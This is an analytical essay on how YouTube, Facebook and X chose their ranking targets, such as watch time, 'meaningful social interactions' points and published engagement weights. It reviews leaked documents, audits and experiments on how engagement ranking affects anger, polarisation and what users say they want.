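None of these designs isolates the effect of changing the target, which would take an A/B test that an outside auditor can't run. YouTube also made another change in the same years. In 2019 it began to demote "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules but don't. Human evaluators rate a sample of videos for accuracy and potential harm, a model extends their judgements to the rest, and the result can override clicks, watch time and survey answers. If an audit after 2019 finds few extreme recommendations, that may be due more to the demotion than to the satisfaction surveys, which YouTube itself considered inadequate for limiting such recommendations.

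YouTube reports that the demotion cut American watch time on recommended borderline videos by 70% among people who did not subscribe to the channels concerned. That figure leaves out subscribers, who do much of the extreme viewing according to the independent research. By 2021 YouTube put the share of borderline viewing that came from its recommendations at significantly below 1%, with a goal of less than 0.5% of all views. YouTube also decides what counts as borderline. If half a percent held for hours as well as views, it would come to 5 million hours a day.

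In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's home pages and demoted them. The company says watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving the videos alone. If that is right, the old recommender had been showing people more of these videos than was good even for its own target, watch time, much as Kuaishou's had done with long videos.

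## Facebook's points for comments and reshares

YouTube had moved from clicks to minutes watched in 2012. By the end of 2017 Facebook had decided it was giving minutes too much weight. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than talking to one another, and he said he expected time on Facebook to fall. Facebook called the new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

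Most of the detail about MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. They also show a less public motive, which was concern about declining activity. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. The teams that studied the decline never fully explained it, but they suspected that professional video was crowding out posts by individuals.

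Publishers learned early on which posts Facebook would favour. In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Mosseri, the head of News Feed, announced that Facebook would show fewer posts from publishers and businesses. Pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most reach, while posts that started conversations would do better. Facebook would also keep demoting "engagement bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting.

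### What each action was worth

Staff had little more than a month to decide how many likes a comment was worth. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. So the weights partly reflected what people valued and partly what kept them posting. The scale for the first half of 2018 was:

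| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained about five or more different words. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people were only members of the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. The two accounts of the scale differ only on invitations, where Hagey and Horwitz list a reply to an invite at 5 points and a significant RSVP at 30.

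A holiday photograph with 30 likes and one long comment, all from friends, would earn 60 points. A post about immigration with 5 likes, 4 angry reactions and 6 long comments, also all from friends, would earn 5 + 20 + 180 = 205. If all of the responses to the immigration post had come from strangers, it would still earn 61.5, slightly more than the photograph. The points depended on who responded and how much they wrote, but not on whether a comment was hostile or kind.

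The survey asked people about types of interaction and relationship. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the document mentions no questions about what the posts or comments contained. Many respondents said they placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

Reshares nevertheless mattered a lot for public posts. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement*, quote a leaked document that explains why. MSI counted only interactions between friends, so a reader's like on a newspaper article did not count. The article could add to MSI only if the reader reshared it and friends then commented on it or reshared it again. Facebook's software predicted how much of this later activity, which staff called "downstream MSI", each post would generate, and moved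 posts up the feed accordingly.

### What staff, publishers and parties reported

The change worked at first on Facebook's own metrics. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day, while time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But according to a November 2019 research note described by Metz, MSI increased the time people spent looking at their News Feeds during 2018. The two sources may be measuring different things, since News Feed is only part of Facebook.

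The gains were uneven. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing daily use among Android owners in India, and by the end of September they had chosen 11 countries where the feed would mix MSI with more video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits. Many users had already said in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018 that their feeds had got worse.

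That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were the ones going viral. He cited a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal stories did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

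In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that political parties had told them of similar pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions towards what did well on Facebook.

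Most of these witnesses had reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame Facebook for its own attacks. Spain had also just been through violent clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made its politics angrier however Facebook ranked posts. A staff analysis in November 2018 gives Peretti's complaint some independent support. It found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and websites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. That is a correlation, but it shows publishers had something to gain from angry comments.

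Publishers also benefited from provoking anger before 2018. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2017 report that highly political publishers were especially good at doing this, and a 2019 report that Facebook's change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns. MSI probably strengthened an existing incentive. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said more broadly that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed.

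### Changing the weights

*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes how Facebook several times changed the weight of the angry reaction, which had been worth five likes since 2017. Facebook cut all the reaction emojis to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

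By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed treating the emojis differently that year, but the company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute because it was reluctant to rank one emotion above another. When it finally removed the angry reaction from the formula, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

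That result is less surprising given how rarely people used the angry reaction. A 2020 document recorded 429 million angry reactions a week against 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, the angry reactions added up to about 2.1 billion points, or 3% of what likes contributed. They mattered because they were concentrated on a small set of posts.

The same revision stopped single-character comments from counting. Until then, a comment containing only "." was worth 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed. Facebook also gave extra weight to features it wanted people to adopt. Live video could count up to 600 times as much as other posts, until the company capped the multiple at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

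High scores also undermined other corrections. Facebook demoted suspect posts by cutting their scores, for example by half. The average post scored a few hundred, so halving its score usually pushed it well down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Those posts could stay at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

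Early tests showed that giving less weight to downstream MSI, the comments and reshares predicted further down the chain of sharing, reduced the spread of false civic and health content. Facebook made that change for civic and health content in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

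### Why producers matter

Changing the weights first reorders the posts that already exist. Meta's *Ranking and Content* calls these posts the "inventory", meaning everything that a person's friends, groups and followed pages have recently posted. But the people who write the posts can see which ones reach more people. If long comments increase reach, a publisher makes more posts of the kind that get them. This changes the inventory that the ranking chooses from, and the results again influence what people post.

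The Polish party's estimate can show how much this second step adds. Suppose the new ranking makes a negative post twice as likely to appear as a positive one. The share of negative posts among those people see would be:

| | Half the posts are negative | 80% of the posts are negative |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking ignores tone | 50% | 80% |
| Negative posts twice as likely to appear | 67% | 89% |

The new ranking alone raises the share of negative posts people see from 50% to 67%. The party's adaptation raises it to 89%. If Facebook then went back to the old ranking, 80% of the posts people saw would still be negative until the party changed what it posted.

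An ordinary A/B test would miss the larger increase. Facebook says it tested three versions of MSI on a subset of users before launch. When only 1% of users get a new formula, a publisher still gets 99% of its reach under the old one and has no reason to change what it makes. Both test groups also see posts from the same pool. The test would show the rise from 50% to 67%, but the rise to 89% would come after launch, when no group remained on the old formula for comparison.

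### A model of who shares

Germano and colleagues (*Journal of Public Economics*, 2026) show that a ranking can push up extreme posts even if producers change nothing. In their model, the views of a large population and a fixed stock of news items are both spread in a bell curve around the truth. People can see only which side an item is on until they click it. They may then "highlight" it, meaning like or share it, if it comes close to their own view.

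The model assumes that people with extreme views highlight more. In the simplest version of its formula, someone at the exact centre never highlights. Someone one standard deviation from the centre has a 39% chance of being a person who highlights, and at two standard deviations the chance is 86%. The platform gives each click one point and each highlight η extra points. It puts the items with the most points at the top, where more people click on them.

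Suppose 5% of the people who click on a moderate item highlight it, as do 20% of those who click on an extreme item. If highlights don't count, both items earn one point per click. If a highlight earns 30 points, the moderate item averages 1 + 30 × 0.05 = 2.5 points per click and the extreme one averages 1 + 30 × 0.20 = 7. The extreme item then ranks higher, gets more clicks and collects more highlights.

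Germano and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that raising η increases engagement, misinformation and polarisation together. They measure misinformation as the distance between the truth and the items people click on. In their simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased that distance from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what the two sides read from 1.8 to 2.8.

The result depends on who does the sharing. If moderates highlight as readily as extremists, raising η reduces misinformation and polarisation instead, because most people are near the centre and their highlights move items near the truth up the ranking. The researchers think this may be the case for sport, entertainment or reviews. For political news, they rely on a study of over 10 million American Facebook users, in which people at the ideological extremes accounted for a disproportionate amount of the sharing.

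They then looked for the predicted effect in surveys from before and after January 2018. The Italian data, with about 26,500 responses from June 2017 to June 2018, let them compare people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not. Before the change, 36% of Italians placed themselves outside the centre, centre-left and centre-right. Afterwards that share rose by 4.6 percentage points more among the internet users, and the difference appeared from the third month. Hostility towards other parties, compared with warmth towards one's own, also rose by about 0.12 standard deviations more. (The paper's text puts this at around 0.9, which doesn't fit its own table.)

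The US analysis compared Facebook users with users of other social media, using six survey waves between January 2016 and July 2019 with about 11,200 responses. The share of respondents calling themselves very liberal or very conservative had been 19%, and it rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users than among the others, depending on the statistical controls.

These comparisons cover the whole platform, which an experiment on a few users cannot do, but they can't show that MSI caused the difference, because anything else that affected Facebook users differently in those years could have produced the same pattern. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, so the researchers use "the internet" as a proxy. Italy also had an election campaign in early 2018, although the results hold when the researchers leave out January to March. The American survey waves came at irregular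 intervals, which makes it hard to check whether the two groups were following parallel trends beforehand.

### A simulation of adaptation

The model assumes a fixed stock of news, so it leaves out what BuzzFeed and the parties described. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) isolates that part in a different setting, by simulating web documents that compete for high rankings in an AI search engine. In each of 20 rounds, one language model ranked the documents that might answer a query. A simple statistical model then found the five features, out of 25 such as length, headings and density of statistics, that best distinguished the top tenth. A second language model rewrote about 29% of the other documents to resemble the top tenth, and a third rated the documents' quality.

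The ranker never changed, but the correlation between a document's closeness to the winning profile and its quality fell in all six subject areas, by 0.068 on average. For news it dropped from 0.164 to 0.060. When the researchers had documents rewritten towards randomly chosen features instead, the correlation for news fell by only 0.036, and for retail and debate it rose slightly. This suggests that pursuing the ranking, rather than rewriting itself, caused most of the decline.

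Average quality did not generally fall, and in retail it rose. The correlations were weak to start with and stayed positive. The simulated writers were also instructed to preserve factual claims and invent nothing, so they could not replace a policy post with an attack, as a party can. Real publishers can plan ahead and watch their rivals, real rankers get retrained, and the language model's quality ratings correlated only moderately with people's (0.58). CHASE supports the general claim that a fixed ranking loses some of its value as producers adapt to it, but provides little evidence of how large the effect was on Facebook.

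### The case for ranking by engagement

Platforms have a serious reason to rank by engagement, which Tom Cunningham explains in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), an essay for the Integrity Institute, a group of people who work on platform safety. He observes that platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement because doing so increases retention, which they would choose over engagement if they had to. He adds that the most engaging posts are often low in quality, and that such posts typically hurt retention. But "sensitive" posts, such as abuse, nudity and fierce partisanship, are often good for both engagement and retention, and users often prefer them. Cunningham says platforms would rather not show these posts, but don't want to be seen removing political content.

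Cunningham reports that people with engagement-ranked feeds typically use a platform on 1% to 9% more days in the long run than people with unranked feeds, and spend at least 10% more time there. In a 2018 Facebook experiment, removing most of the ranking had cut time spent by 3% after ten days, and time spent was still falling. Facebook's measure of meaningful social interactions (MSI) fell by about 20%, and people saw 15% fewer political posts.

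The largest published test came from academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), participants who kept Facebook's ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut time on Facebook by about 21% (from 173% of the average to 137%). On Instagram, the cut was about 10%.

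The chronological feed increased the share of political posts people saw by 15% on Facebook and 5% on Instagram, and it showed them more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, people also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. A related experiment that removed reshares from people's feeds also left polarisation unchanged, but it reduced participants' knowledge of the news.

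Political content fell in the 2018 experiment and rose in the 2020 one. The 2018 experiment kept some of Facebook's ranking rules, including those meant to limit harmful posts, so the two experiments tested different feeds. Facebook had also reduced the weight of downstream sharing for civic posts a few months before the 2020 experiment, so the ranked feed may already have been limiting political content.

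The 2020 result is good evidence that switching one person to a chronological feed for three months does little to change that person's politics, but much weaker evidence about what MSI did to Facebook as a whole. The participants' friends, favourite publishers and politicians were still writing for the ranked feed, so the experiment did not measure any effect of ranking on what they posted. Participants were also heavier users than average, and three months may be too short to change opinions that took years to form. The Italian survey effect, if it is real, took months to appear even with the whole country on the new ranking.

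A chronological feed is also an awkward comparison. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* points out that people follow pages and join groups assuming that software will filter the results. Without a filter, the most frequent posters dominate the feed. Removing hostile posts instead may have a different effect. In a 2024 experiment with 1,256 American users of X, filtering out posts that expressed partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes did change how people felt about their opponents, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

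### What an interest in retention corrects

Thrilling headlines that lead to false or empty stories gain Facebook clicks, but readers who are disappointed often enough open the app less. This hurts the company as well as its readers, so it has a reason to correct the ranking. Cunningham says Facebook demotes copied articles, headlines that withhold information and links to pages full of advertisements, and that in most cases its experiments confirmed that these demotions improved long-run retention.

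He also explains why readers can't solve the problem by ignoring such headlines. Honest publishers choose their most appealing headline from the true ones, while dishonest publishers can choose from anything they make up, so false headlines are concentrated among the most appealing. In his model, a true headline is worth as much to the reader as it promises, and a false one is worth nothing. Readers learn to be sceptical, and the system settles at a point where a headline with appeal s, above some level k, has a k/s chance of being true. If k is 10, a headline with an appeal of 20 is true half the time and is worth 10 on average. Readers keep clicking because the gamble is fair, but they would be better off if the platform removed the false headlines.

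A hostile political post, by contrast, may draw in a reader who enjoys the fight and comes back tomorrow to continue it. The people harmed may be the target of the abuse, or voters in a country whose parties have stopped posting about policy, and Facebook does not lose their visits as a result.

Cunningham gives a formula for how much weight a company that cares only about retention should give each feature of a post. If engagement e and another feature q are both measured on a standard scale and everything follows a bell curve, the best weight on q is

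(ρq − γρe) / (1 − γ²),

where ρq and ρe are the correlations of q and of engagement with retention, and γ is the correlation between q and engagement. Suppose engagement correlates at 0.3 with retention. Quality correlates at 0.2 with retention and at −0.2 with engagement, so its weight is (0.2 + 0.06) / 0.96, or about 0.27. The company should promote good posts beyond what their engagement earns them. Now suppose hostility also correlates at 0.2 with retention, but at +0.2 with engagement. Its weight is (0.2 − 0.06) / 0.96, or about 0.15. This is positive too, so the company would do best by promoting hostile posts beyond what their engagement earns them.

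Companies don't go that far, because advertisers, app stores, regulators and their own staff object to such content. Cunningham estimates that moderation often makes up around 5% of a platform's total costs, although its effect on retention is usually tiny. But platforms are wary of judging political posts openly, so they often demote posts based on patterns of sharing or reacting that tend to accompany hostility. Facebook's changes to the angry reaction and to downstream MSI are both examples.

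A company can be slow to correct a measure even when the correction does it no harm. Facebook removed the angry reaction from its formula more than a year after its own researchers had linked the reaction to misinformation, and the removal did not reduce activity. Cunningham argues that this happens because engineers can easily check a prediction of clicks, while quality is hard to define and invites accusations of bias. In 2020 Facebook told News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to speak only of what users preferred.

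Germano and colleagues suggest a small tax on platforms for each like or share, to address the harms that retention does not correct. In their model, the tax makes a high weight on highlights less profitable, so the platform lowers the weight without a regulator having to judge any post. But in the same model, a lower weight makes things worse on subjects where moderates share as much as extremists. They therefore suggest that the tax could apply only to subjects such as politics and health, though somebody would then have to decide which posts are about those subjects.

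## Twitter and X: what people engage with and what they say they want

Facebook's point scale became public through leaked documents. Twitter published its own in March 2023. Elon Musk had bought the company the previous autumn, and he renamed it X later in 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that no major social media platform had published its scale before. Researchers have also used browser extensions to record what the platform shows people, and then asked those people what they would like to see.

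### The published weights

Twitter's ranking score in 2023 was a weighted sum of ten predicted actions. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, so a reply counted 27 times as much as a like with the same predicted probability. Social Media Today reported that a reply had a weight of 75 if the tweet's author then engaged with it.

X has since rebuilt the software. In January 2026 it published the new code and Musk promised an update every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. A neural network based on Grok, the model behind the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, now makes the predictions. The final score is still a weighted combination of those predictions, according to xAI's *X algorithm*, but the company at first left out the weights. Researchers complained in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm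 isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the January code was of little use to anyone trying to understand how X works.

X released its working weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote or send by direct message | 5 |
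| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

A reply now counted ten times as much as a like, down from 27 times. But for original posts by people who follow the user and are followed back, the weight on a reply rose to 20, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting the post. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a large weight to affect the score. Some readers of the code concluded instead that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X added a comment the next day to correct them.

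Suppose the model predicts that a user will like a friend's photograph with probability 8%, reply to it with probability 0.5% and press "not interested" with probability 0.05%. For a provocative remark, the figures are 2%, 3% and 0.4%. On likes and replies alone, the remark scores 0.16 and the photograph 0.065. The formula then subtracts 43.2 times the chance of "not interested", which lowers the photograph's score to 0.043 and the remark's to −0.013, so a 0.4% chance of that response is enough to put the remark below the photograph.

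Anyone can still look up the weights, but they change every few weeks. Mick, a user commenting on the releases in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that by early December 2026 the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. One "not interested" therefore offset about 79 likes, down from about 86 in August, although Mick presents the change as a growing penalty.

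Mick also describes an attempt to stop people from gaming the formula. In November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's documentation, predicted replies don't count towards the ranking of a post labelled as reply bait. The public code omits the final switch for this rule, so outsiders can't confirm that it is in force.

Which posts X promotes depends on both the weights and the model's predictions, which are based on private data about what users did before. Narayanan pointed out in 2023 that the code was therefore not enough to explain why a given person saw a given tweet. But he praised the formula for giving a high weight to negative feedback and for apparently ignoring whether people merely paused over a tweet while scrolling. Counting those pauses would have rewarded posts that people can't help staring at.

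X has since moved towards counting time. The August 2026 formula adds 0.004 for each second a user is predicted to spend on a post. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported Musk's statement that X was building models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading. Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026) relays an estimate by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that average time on X in the United States had grown by almost 40%, starting around July, while the number of users was fairly stable until November. The firm's analyst could not fully attribute the rise to the football World Cup, world events or the American elections, and did not rule out a fault in the data. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show whether people are happier with what they see.

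### Asking people about their own timelines

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users that question directly. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults through an online crowd-working site, all of whom used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and hid the page while collecting them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

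Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, which appeared in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was about a political or social issue, they placed it on a scale from far left to far right, judged whether its author was hostile to political opponents, and said whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

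The table shows the main differences between the ranked and chronological tweets. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers about chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
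| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Anger stood out even more among political tweets, where the ranking raised the anger authors expressed by 0.75 and the anger readers felt by 0.37. Readers felt more of all four emotions with the ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep whatever makes people come back.

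The last two rows bear on engagement as a proxy for what people want. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. But when asked about the tweets themselves, people preferred the ranked ones only slightly, and they liked the ranked timeline's political tweets less than the most recent ones from accounts they followed. Engagement was a weak guide to what people said they wanted for most tweets, and a misleading one for political tweets.

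One reason to compare against a chronological timeline is that people choose whom to follow. If Twitter showed someone angry tweets only because she followed angry people, both timelines would show her equally angry tweets. The comparison is imperfect, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge. People follow accounts that the ranking showed them, and users learn to write the kind of tweets it promotes. Both habits would make the chronological timeline more like the ranked one, so the audit may understate the ranking's long-run effect.

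The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, with 53% of participants under 35, against 33% in the survey. Participants also considered every tweet in turn, whereas people normally scroll past many of them. To check the judgements of anger and hostility, the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, label the same tweets, and the results were broadly similar.

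### Ranking by the answers

The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the roughly twenty tweets they had collected. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want more, and kept the ten with the highest scores. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

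Almost all of the stated-preference timeline's reduction in partisan tweets came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and its reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer Republican attacks on Democrats, but about as many Democratic attacks on Republicans. The timeline also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made readers feel about either side.

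When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side, which suggests that this side effect is avoidable. The experiment also had very few tweets to choose from, far fewer than a platform would have, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them. People might welcome civil tweets from political opponents, but few may have made it into the pool.

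The finding also conflicts with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss. That study found that ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. People may favour their own race by reflex and correct for it when they stop to think, whereas their preference for their own party seems to persist after reflection.

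### Likes, replies and values

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later study, helps to explain which behaviour is a misleading signal for the ranking. It surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. The study then compared the order in which each person ranked the values with the order expressed in the posts, using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one reverses the other.

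People had chosen accounts that matched their values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30 between their own values and those in the posts available to them. But their values correlated at −0.15 with the values that made X more likely to promote a post. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

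To find the cause, the researchers looked at what participants did during the next 24 hours. The posts people liked or reposted tended to fit their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For the posts they replied to, the correlation was only 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. People often reply to disagree, but a formula that gives replies a high weight counts those replies as a sign that they want more posts like that.

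This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The behavioural data consisted of 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If the 6.8% share of replies that Epstein and colleagues report applies here, only about 65 of these were replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's summary of the study, claims that users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable, which goes well beyond the paper's figures on likes and reposts. It also says that the team's browser extension, which reorders a feed by the user's stated values, could end up merely echoing personal tastes.

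### Do the feeds change opinions?

Neither audit shows that X's ranking changes what people believe after they close the app. The three-month experiment at Meta in 2020 found no significant effect on political attitudes when people switched to a chronological feed. A field experiment on X did find a significant effect, but only for people who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one.

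In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Nature, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed increased engagement and moved opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They also became more critical of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump.

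Turning the ranking off had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that X's ranking promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. People who went back to the chronological feed still followed those activists, so they kept seeing their posts.

The X result largely doesn't conflict with the Meta experiment, which only tested turning the ranking off. People had used Facebook's ranked feed for years, so any effect it had on them might have come before the experiment. But the platforms and years differ, so the X result doesn't prove that Facebook's ranking had changed anybody's opinions. The X users whose views changed had also started on the chronological feed, and they may respond differently from the majority who never left the ranked one.

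The two experiments had consistent results on polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in party loyalty or in how warmly people felt towards each party, whichever way they switched.

A 2024 experiment changed how people felt about the opposing political party by altering how many hostile posts they saw in their X feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) published it in Science as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They did not need X's cooperation because they used a browser extension that reordered the feed as it loaded, with a language model to spot hostile or antidemocratic posts. For ten days, some participants saw fewer of these posts and others saw more, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

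Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by about two points, and seeing more lowered them by about the same amount. The researchers compare this with the change in American attitudes over roughly three years. The effect did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans.

That result can be reconciled with the earlier null results. A chronological feed changes many things at once. At Meta, it reduced uncivil language but increased untrustworthy content, and the two changes may have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one kind of post and left the rest of the feed mostly unchanged. The effect was also small, at two points out of 100, and a cruder change to the feed could easily produce one too small to detect. The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts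 affect how people feel about their opponents in the short run. Ten days is too short to show how long the effect lasts, and the study doesn't measure how much hostility X's ranking adds.

### Why people engage with what they don't want

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, offers a general explanation she calls functional misalignment, a mismatch between the predictable behaviour a system optimises for and what people want, need or value. The system may work exactly as its engineers designed it and still serve people badly.

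Lerman starts from psychologists' distinction between System 1, which reacts quickly and automatically, and System 2, which deliberates. Quick reactions are more frequent and more consistent across people, so a model trained to predict behaviour learns them best. The feedback loop then strengthens this bias, which can produce results that nobody chose across millions of users.

One of her examples is the MusicLab experiment, in which people listened to songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that got a few early downloads moved up the list and got more. The same songs ended up with very different popularity in identical set-ups, and their quality, measured in a separate group, was a poor predictor of their popularity. This shows how a feedback loop can make popularity a poor guide to quality, even without personalisation.

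The paper's argument rests on other people's studies and covers a lot of ground. Lerman extends it to adolescents' mental health, for example, while noting that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the harm. The results on X also fit the two-system account less neatly than one might expect. Likes matched people's values and replies did not, even though a like takes one tap and a reply takes thought and typing. The effort an action takes is evidently a poor guide to whether it expresses what someone wants.

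*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the conflict between impulse and reflection mathematically. Each user has an impulsive side, which takes the next item if it is tempting, and a reflective side, which weighs the item's value against other uses of the time. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, but once the user is there, it decides whether to continue only when the impulsive side isn't tempted. The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, but it can still fail because it observes only how much they consume.

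As a simplified example, suppose a good post is worth 3 points to a user, and she could get 1 point by spending the same time on something else. Each good post then leaves her 2 points better off. After the good posts run out, the rest are worth nothing, so each one leaves her 1 point worse off. On reflection, she would want to stop when the good posts run out. But if each further post has a 90% chance of tempting her, she will look at nine more on average before she stops (0.9 / 0.1 = 9).

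| Feed | Good posts | Chance that each further post tempts her | Posts viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 14 | 0% | 14 | 28 |
| Tempting | 5 | 90% | 14 | 1 |
| More tempting | 5 | 95% | 24 | −9 |

The platform logs 14 views per visit for both the useful feed and the tempting feed, although one is worth 28 times as much to her as the other. If the platform took views as a sign of enjoyment, it would rate these two feeds equally and the third above both. A short A/B test would support choosing the third feed, because views rise from 14 to 24.

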